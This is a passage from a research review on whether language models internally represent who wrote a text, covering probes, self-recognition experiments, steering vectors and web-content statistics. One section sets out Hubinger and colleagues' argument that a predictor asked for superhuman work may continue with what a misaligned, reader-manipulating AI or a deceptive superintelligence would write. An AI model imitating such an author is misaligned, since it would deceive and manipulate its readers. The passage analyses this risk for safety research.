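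Quaremba and colleagues did not run a control task, but their design partly addresses the concern. They compressed the states to 100 dimensions, tested the probes on new texts, and found that a few dozen examples were enough to train them. Laubrock's check with shuffled labels is easier to pass than a control task, because with shuffled labels the probe has no rule to apply to new texts.

Comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the words tests whether the network's processing adds anything. In Laubrock's experiments, word frequencies did as well as the probes. Quaremba and colleagues compared their probes with 16 other detectors, including RoBERTa, a small language model they trained for detection, but none based on word counts. Simple cues may therefore explain some of the high scores. On the scientific texts, a probe reached an AUC of 0.85 from the first 25 characters. Four or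 five words can hardly reveal much about an author, so the human and machine texts in that collection probably open with different stock phrases.

The transfer between languages is harder to attribute to vocabulary, because Russian and Chinese posts share very few words. They do share punctuation, emoji, links and differences in length. A classifier that used only those features would show how much of the transfer they explain.

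Word counts also do not explain why the answers about chats correlated with a news probe in Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment. The correlation hardly weakened when he controlled for a word-frequency classifier's score (a partial correlation of 0.63), and that score added almost nothing of its own (0.06).

Why should a network's states ever be better evidence than the words? In one sense they cannot be. The network computes its states from the text, so they contain at most as much information about the author as the text does. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that processing can increase. It depends on a class V of decoders, such as all linear ones:

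usable information = H_V(A) − H_V(A | S)

H_V(A) is the lowest average log loss that a decoder in V can reach when predicting the author type A with no input, and H_V(A | S) is the lowest it can reach given S, which may be the words or the states of some layer. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, H_V(A) is 1 bit. If the best linear decoder has a loss of 0.6 bits on the words and 0.2 bits on the states, the network has raised the usable information from 0.4 to 0.8 bits without adding any information about the author.

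To apply this to authorship, the researcher has to give the same kind of decoder all the words in the passage. Comparing layers at the last token can mislead. On the four tasks in TSM, probes on the first layer reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for the average over all layers. The later layers may have computed something about the author, but the last token's state after one layer has also had little chance to take in information from the rest of the passage. When Laubrock averaged the input vectors of all the words in a chat, the average did about as well as the deep layers.

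The definition also implies that a class of decoders that includes the linear ones can extract at least as much usable information as the linear ones alone. Quaremba and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones, and concluded that the boundary is mostly linear. The nonlinear probes probably did worse because they overfitted the training texts. The result shows that a linear probe is the better practical choice, but not whether the network encodes authorship linearly.

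None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, tests this by removing the information:

1. Train a probe to find the direction w, scaled to length 1, that best separates the classes.
2. Remove that direction from every state h by replacing h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
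4. Let the network continue from the altered states and compare its predictions with those it makes after losing the same number of random directions.

If the network uses machineness to predict text, its log loss should rise more after this removal than after the random one. A larger rise would support the claim that the network uses the removed quantity in prediction, but that quantity could still be style, because removing information about polish would also make predictions worse. Quaremba and colleagues did not remove their direction, and they leave its causal role to future work. Their result supports only the claim that an outsider can decode author type in many settings.

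Intervention results also need careful interpretation. In 17 combinations of model, text collection and layer, Laubrock shifted the model's state at the answer position towards the AI texts. In six of them, this moved the answer more than nearly all control directions did, each time towards "human". He treats this as a consistency check. The direction is the difference between average states at the position where the model produces its answer, so shifting along it will mostly reproduce a difference already present in the answers.

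### Recognising one's own text

Other researchers have asked models whether they wrote a given text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can to some extent tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning can make them very good at it. This ability was associated with a preference for their own outputs. Davidson and colleagues, using other prompts, found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose whichever answer they considered best. A model that prefers its own style can therefore appear to recognize its own writing when it has to choose between two texts.

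Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for the source of the ability. In one experiment, they showed the model a single text and the task it was written for, and asked whether the model had written it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one. This measure is close to an AUC.

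| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles (CNN) | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0 | 50.3 |
| Answers based on Wikipedia (DOLLY) | 52.3 | 49.5 |
| Continuations of various texts (SAD) | 65.8 | 48.5 |

The chat model was better than chance on all but the Wikipedia answers. Its best result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Its own texts had much lower perplexity than the human ones, but perplexity barely correlated with its judgments, so it was not simply classifying texts by how predictable they were to it. In most cases, it would have done better by relying on perplexity.

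Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned its own style during post-training. They argue that if it were only responding to how familiar a text seemed, the base model should have done equally well. But each model had to recognise its own texts, and the base model probably had the harder task, since its text is closer to human text. The base model has also had little training in answering questions. Testing both models on the chat model's texts would make the comparison fairer.

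They then looked for a direction inside the chat model. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly labeled its own text as its own and the human text as not, averaged the difference between its states for the two, and removed the parts that only reflected answer words such as "Yes" or "I". Adding this vector in layers 14 to 16 could make the model label any text in the test as its own, and subtracting it could make the model label any text as not its own, whoever had written it. When they removed the direction entirely, the model labeled far fewer texts as its own. Adding it did not make the model answer "yes" to an unrelated question about people's names, although subtracting it strongly had a modest effect on those answers.

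This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot give, that the direction affects what the model claims. It is weaker evidence that the direction normally carries information about the true author, because Ackerman and Panickssery built the vector only from correct answers. In those cases the model claimed every text it had written and disowned every human one, so the vector may encode the claim rather than the authorship. They partly meet this objection with another experiment, in which they added the vector only while the model read the text, not where it answered, and the model's judgements still changed. The experiments did not test whether the model uses the direction to predict ordinary text.

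Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found a gap between models' internal states and their answers, like the one in Laubrock's experiments. They showed three models with about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 39% of the time on average, and the Llama and DeepSeek models about 49%. Yet the states for a model's own texts differed in structure from those for other texts. Using labelled texts, Zhou and colleagues found the main directions along which each group's final-layer states spread. They assigned each new text to the group whose directions captured more of its state, then edited the state so that the model gave the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

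The new accuracies are those of an outside classifier, because the labelled texts and the comparison of directions determine whether the model wrote a text, and the edit then makes the model output that result. They support only the claim that self-authorship is decodable, not Zhou and colleagues' description of the edit as awakening an awareness that the models already had. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the bad answers to information lost when the final state is turned into probabilities over the vocabulary. This seems doubtful, because the vocabulary has many more entries than the state has numbers, so the full list of probabilities can preserve nearly everything in the state. Most of the loss comes from looking at only two entries, "Yes" and "No".

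### "I wrote this" and "a machine wrote this"

A model that can tell its own text from human text may only be detecting that a machine wrote it. To show that it recognises itself, it has to tell its own text from that of other machines. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed the chat model pairs of texts, it initially did this well on three of the four collections. However, its own texts were often longer. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the model could still tell its texts from human ones but mostly lost the ability to tell them from other machines'. Zhou and colleagues' classifier shows a similar pattern for Qwen, whose texts it told from human texts with 99.5% accuracy, from ChatGPT's with 94% and from Llama's with 66%. Llama's texts, though, were no easier to tell from human texts than from ChatGPT's.

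Computer code gives little support for self-recognition either. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked five models whether they had written particular programs. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on their own code and on other code, ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%. In the best case, Grok claimed 89% of its own programs and 72% of the others, a d′ of about 0.6. GPT-5 never claimed any of 1,668 programs, and sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that it could not know. *Know Thyself?* (2025) also found that most models rarely claim a text, and that they could not reliably pick the right generator from a list of candidates. A model that always denies authorship may be following a policy about what it should claim, so its denials alone are weak evidence about what it represents.

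It isn't clear what "I" refers to when a model labels a text as its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had one model write and judge texts while playing different characters. As a pirate, it labeled the dragon's text as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it did so for the pirate's text with a probability of only 0.30. The same network wrote both texts, so if its answers tracked which network produced a text, they should not depend on the character.

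Some evidence for self-recognition doesn't depend on asking the model a question. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-trained models predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after another model's, even when both models play the same character. This links self-authorship to prediction more directly than any of the questionnaires do. But a model could also become more confident without estimating who wrote the text, simply because its own text leads to passages it predicts well. Still, perplexity alone doesn't fully explain what the model's internal states contain. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier on those states could tell a model's own news summaries from reference summaries without seeing the prompt, whereas perplexity was not consistently better than chance for the Llama models. Since the comparison was with reference summaries and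 not another model's, the classifier may again have detected machine text in general.

Exposure to an author's writing probably matters a great deal for identifying that author. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to name the writers of various texts. The models named the right person for 58–61% of texts by the writers they rated most familiar, and for 1–4% of texts by those they rated least familiar. The models can evidently connect a text with a particular author, which is a finer distinction than human versus machine, although they may be using subject matter as well as style. A new model has presumably been trained on little text that bears its own name, which may be one reason why it identifies famous writers more easily than itself.

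Post-training seems to have different effects on a model's ability to recognise its own text and its ability to recognise AI text in general. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, only the chat model could recognise its own text, whereas in Laubrock's, post-training on average made models worse at classifying texts as AI-written or not. The experiments used different models, languages and texts, so the contrast is only suggestive. Even so, a direction that controls whether a model outputs "I wrote this" cannot be treated as a variable that tracks whether any machine wrote the text, and a model that denies writing any of its texts may still represent them as machine-written.

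## Whether an inferred author changes what the model writes next

A model can continue a text without naming its author. If it estimates the author, the estimate matters because it changes the words the model produces next. When people use a language model as a predictor, their results depend on whose words it predicts.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, write a short article called "The future of AI" and then added "This article was written by". The model continued with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly below the title, it wrote "Sophia". The article seems to have made an AI author more probable. But this was a single sample from a post-trained model, on a topic that AI writers often cover. A byline at the end may also just be more typical of AI-written articles.

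### From a request for better work to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues fear that the same inference could make a capable predictor dangerous. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A predictor continues a prompt with what would most probably follow it in the kind of data it was trained on.
2. To do this well, it treats the prompt as evidence about how the text came about, including who wrote it.
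3. Some prompts ask for work beyond anything people have produced, which people are unlikely to write.
4. As AI systems improve, an AI becomes the more probable author of such work.
5. Some of the AI systems that could write it may be misaligned, which means that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and may write in order to manipulate readers.
6. So the predictor may continue the prompt with its best guess at what a misaligned AI would write.

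Users have to ask for better work because a predictor produces a probable continuation, which is often mediocre. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution, as most articles with that title probably would. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Someone who wants a real solution therefore has to describe circumstances in which somebody would have found one.

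The likely author of a piece of work depends on how good AI systems were when it was produced. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, while a sufficiently strong game from 2022 almost certainly came from a program. A predictor that has learned this about chess could make the same inference about research.

The training data does not need to contain any text by a misaligned AI. The model only has to assign some probability to such systems existing, and evidence of superhuman work raises that probability. The model also does not have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who is trying to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and that an AI of human ability would be no more trustworthy in that role.

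### Objections to the argument

An impressive title usually has a dull explanation, such as fiction, a joke or an author who promises too much. Suppose that 994 of 1,000 texts with a certain title promise too much, one is a real solution by a person and five are real solutions by an AI. Nearly all of the probability is then on bad articles, as GPT-3.5's first answer suggests. But a user who wants a good article will add evidence, for instance that several experts have checked the proof. If only one in 1,000 of the bad articles would pass such a check, and all the real solutions would, the weights become about 1 to 1 to 5, and an AI is the author with a probability of 71%. The added evidence removes the harmless explanation and leaves the comparison between people and machines. (The numbers are invented.)

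A user could instead try to make AI authors less likely, for example by describing a world where a disaster has destroyed all the computer chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues favour trying such prompts, but only within a limit. If the model gives a 1% probability to a deceptive superintelligence already existing, and such a system could fake any observation, then any prompt describing something less likely than 1% points towards that system. They also consider removing all AI text from the training data so that the model learns never to predict it. But a single missed text would give the model a counterexample, and an AI could still persuade people to write what it wants. Their most modest proposal is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have done.

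However, a network that tracks features of the text can match a mixture model's predictions on ordinary text without reasoning about authors. The difference matters more for the strange prompts in this argument. A network that infers how a text came about could extend the chess example to research it has never seen, whereas one that only learned which words go together might continue the same prompt with a plausible imitation of a research paper that reflects no particular author. The argument therefore depends on a claim about how models generalise, which accuracy on ordinary text does not establish.

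It is also doubtful whether the assistants most people use are predictors in this sense. Post-training rewards answers for being helpful or correct, regardless of who might have written them, so an assistant may solve a hard problem without estimating which author would have solved it. *From Simulation to Enaction* offers some evidence that post-training changes how a model predicts text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's predictions had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (close to certainty) on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Part of this gap comes from the chat format, but only the post-trained model was clearly more confident on its own answers than on other models'. In OLMo 3 32B, this difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

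The paper interprets this as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because even the base model becomes more confident after a run of unsurprising text, and post-training may have strengthened this tendency. Hubinger and colleagues think that fine-tuning may often work like a prompt, by selecting some of the authors the base model could already predict. Developers usually train an assistant to write as an AI, so if they are right, the worry becomes which kind of AI it predicts, and that question is still open.

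### Evidence about the author that is not style

Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a model that continues its own output and may infer that it is doing so. They see no cause for concern if the model is better at writing realistic text than at telling its own text from real text. However, a low detection score is not necessarily reassuring, because a text's date, topic and quality are evidence of who wrote it, as well as its style.

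Suppose that the prior odds of a machine author are 1 to 4, and that a model cannot detect machine style at all, so that style has a likelihood ratio of 1. The date and quality of the text together have a likelihood ratio of 20. Then

posterior odds = 1/4 × 1 × 20 = 5

which is 5 to 1 for a machine, or a probability of 83%. A model with no eye for style would be fairly confident that a machine wrote the text.

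A ratio of 20 could be the product of a ratio of 4 for the date and 5 for the quality. If 90% of the machine texts in the training data date from 2025 or later, but only 22.5% of the human texts do, a date in 2026 has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.225 = 4, which brings the odds to even. If, among texts of that period, work of a certain quality is also five times as common among machine texts as among human texts, the odds become 5 to 1. The quality ratio has to come from texts of the same period, because excellent work was much weaker evidence of a machine in 2015.

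Topic can work in the same way, because an article about AI or a product description for a phone case is more likely to be machine-written than a note about a neighbour's funeral is.

If the model uses the probability that a machine wrote the text so far, its predictions for the next word change. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.20 when a machine is writing and 0.10 when a person is. The model's probability for that word should rise from 0.12 at prior odds of 1 to 4 in favor of a machine to about 0.18 when the odds reach 5 to 1.

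Most detection tests could not reveal such an inference, because good test design removes the evidence for it. Laubrock, for instance, compared a human and a machine summary of each textbook chapter, so the topic gave no evidence of who wrote each one. This is the right way to test for sensitivity to style, but a model that scores 50% on such a test may still respond strongly to a date in a prompt.

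The 83% is the probability of any machine author, malign or not. If the model assigns a one in 100 chance that a machine author is malign, the probability of a malign author is about 0.8%, and a user who drew 120 independent samples should expect one of them to imitate such a system. If the chance is one in 10,000, the user would have to draw 12,000 samples to expect one. The danger of the inference therefore depends heavily on the chance the model assigns to a machine author being malign, which nobody has measured.

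### How much of the web machines write

The prior depends on how common machine text is. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

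Other estimates differ, mostly because they count different things. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues looked only at newly published websites (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026). Axios reported the marketing agency Graphite's analysis of new articles (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

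| Texts counted | Share by machines | Odds of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% | 1 to 3.2 |
| English pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| The same pages, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | 1 to 1.9 |
| New English websites, first half of 2025 (Dolezal and colleagues) | 35% | 1 to 1.9 |
| New English articles and lists, since early 2025 (Axios) | about 50% | 1 to 1 |

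The example's prior odds of 1 to 4 are thus close to the best estimate for the web as a whole, and the even odds after accounting for the date are close to Graphite's figure for new articles.

The gap between 24% and 10% is large. Visokay and colleagues correct for machine texts that the detectors miss, weight their sample to match the web and leave out pages with very little text, whereas Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that one detector flagged. Language does not explain the gap, since machine text is more common in English than in other languages. The 35% figure for dated pages should also be read with care because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10–15% of pages state a publication date, and these pages are not a random subset.

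All these shares include text that a machine only edited. They also describe the web, while a developer's training data may include books, older crawls and pages that passed a quality filter. A model's prior could therefore be well above or below 1 to 4.

A page's domain also helps predict whether AI wrote it. In the samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 9.4% of .com pages but only 0.8% of .gov pages, which makes the odds about 13 times higher on .com. The true ratio may be higher, because the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, so the few flagged .gov pages may all be errors. A predictor that sees a web address could learn this difference without using any feature of the prose.

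### Comparing continuations

Researchers can look for a variable that represents the author without asking the model any questions. The simplest way is to give a base model openings written by people and by machines, matched for topic and length, and compare its continuations.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* comes closest to such a test. The base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B continued the first sentences of 256 human and 256 AI passages, and GPTZero and Pangram scored only the new text. The detectors rated continuations of human openings as slightly more human. This small difference is hard to interpret because a single sentence gives even an ideal predictor little evidence about the author. The human and AI passages also were not matched in pairs, so their content may have differed.

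Instead of scoring samples with a detector, one could measure the model's predictions directly. Let H and M be a human and a machine opening on the same topic, and h and m a human and a machine continuation that fit either opening. Then compute

effect = [log P(m | M) − log P(h | M)] − [log P(m | H) − log P(h | H)]

Suppose that after the machine opening, the machine continuation has a log probability of −190 and the human one −205, a difference of 15. After the human opening, the figures are −200 and −198, a difference of −2. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an effect of 17, so the machine opening has shifted the model's predictions towards machine text relative to the human opening. The subtraction is needed because machine text is often easier to predict after any opening.

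A model that tracks each feature of style separately would show a positive effect too. A stricter test would use openings that differ in vocabulary but contain no typing errors, and count the typing errors in the continuations. If vocabulary typical of human writers made typing errors more likely, the model would at least be connecting features that usually occur together in an author's writing. No published experiment seems to have run this test with human and machine openings.

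### Changing the label and keeping the text

Labels allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher can keep every word of the opening and change only the stated date, author or source. Any change in the continuation must then come from the label.

Models trained with source labels respond to them. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model on texts preceded by codes for their source, some of them web addresses. Given invented CNN addresses for stories about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about different presidents depending on the year in the address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, also put web addresses before the training texts. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made harmful output less likely, and adding an invented address that suggested a quiz site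 improved answers to general knowledge questions. These models evidently use a label to predict what kind of text follows. But a web address identifies a site rather than a type of author, and a model can learn what each site's pages look like without learning who writes them.

Hubinger and colleagues propose labelling training texts with their date and web address. If the labels appear at random points in the text, a researcher can insert a label's marker partway through a passage and see which date or source the model predicts. With a label for author type, a researcher could check in the same way, partway through a continuation, whether the model predicts a human or machine author. This would require reliable labels in the training data, but most web pages are not marked as human-written or machine-written.

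Without such training, a date may affect a model's output differently from how the researcher intends. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. It rejected one article when it was dated 2050 but accepted it when it was dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. This early model, at least, did not use dates reliably enough for the inference in the worked example, and it is an open question whether recent base models do.

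Even a clear effect of the date could have another cause. On English pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. A model could learn that recent text has more dashes without learning that machines wrote much of it. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could combine two labels:

| Date | Stated author | If the date works through the author | If the date works directly |
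|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | Few dashes | Few dashes |
| 2026 | None | More dashes | More dashes |
| 2026 | A person, without AI | Few dashes | More dashes |

This assumes that the model treats the statement about the author as accurate and that people's use of dashes has changed little. The researcher could guard against both problems by repeating the test with several features and several ways of stating who the author is. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or one that varies the quality of an opening and checks whether the model then predicts an AI author.

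### Changing the model's internal state

Other studies suggest that models group authors by traits and use the grouping when they write. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn a "truthful persona" from authors who tend to be right. Before a model began to write an answer, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning on truthful answers about some topics also made answers about others more truthful. In a simplified setting of arithmetic statements, models generalised truthfulness to new cases only if the truthful authors in the training data had something in common. An author variable would link separate features in this way, but the trait here is truthfulness, and both truthful and untruthful authors may be human.

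*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also changed such traits directly. It compared a model's average internal states for answers that showed a trait, such as flattery or malice, with those for answers that did not. Adding the difference to the model's states made its answers show more of the trait. These experiments used post-trained models, and a direction for malice need not represent whether the author is a person or a machine.

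For author type, the experiment would take a base model and go through four steps:

1. Find a direction that separates human from machine text in several genres, including careful imitations.
2. Add it to the model's states while the model continues neutral openings, and count typing errors, dashes and other features in the output.
3. Repeat this with random directions and with directions for formality or polish.
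4. Remove the author direction, and test whether a date or an author label still changes the continuation.

The last step tests whether the direction is involved when the model infers the author from evidence other than style, in this case the date. If the date affects the text through an estimate of the author, removing that estimate should weaken the effect. A direction that only controls polish would pass the second step, but removing it should change the date's effect very little.

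A direction in a model's states can encode a quantity yet have little effect on what the model writes. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, a post-trained model's states encoded the entropy of its output along a curve, but shifting the states along that curve barely changed the entropy. Shifting a representation of how surprising the latest token was did change it. The paper also found that models can report whether someone else wrote the start of their answer, and that this ability uses a different mechanism from the one that makes them more confident on their own text. Similarly, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some leading models drift back to their usual answer after someone inserts a different one, often without reporting that the inserted text was not theirs.

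These results, like Ackerman and Panickssery's steering of authorship claims, concern the difference between a model's own text and text from elsewhere, which may also be machine-written. No one seems to have published the four-step experiment on human and machine authorship, even for small open models, where it would take little compute.
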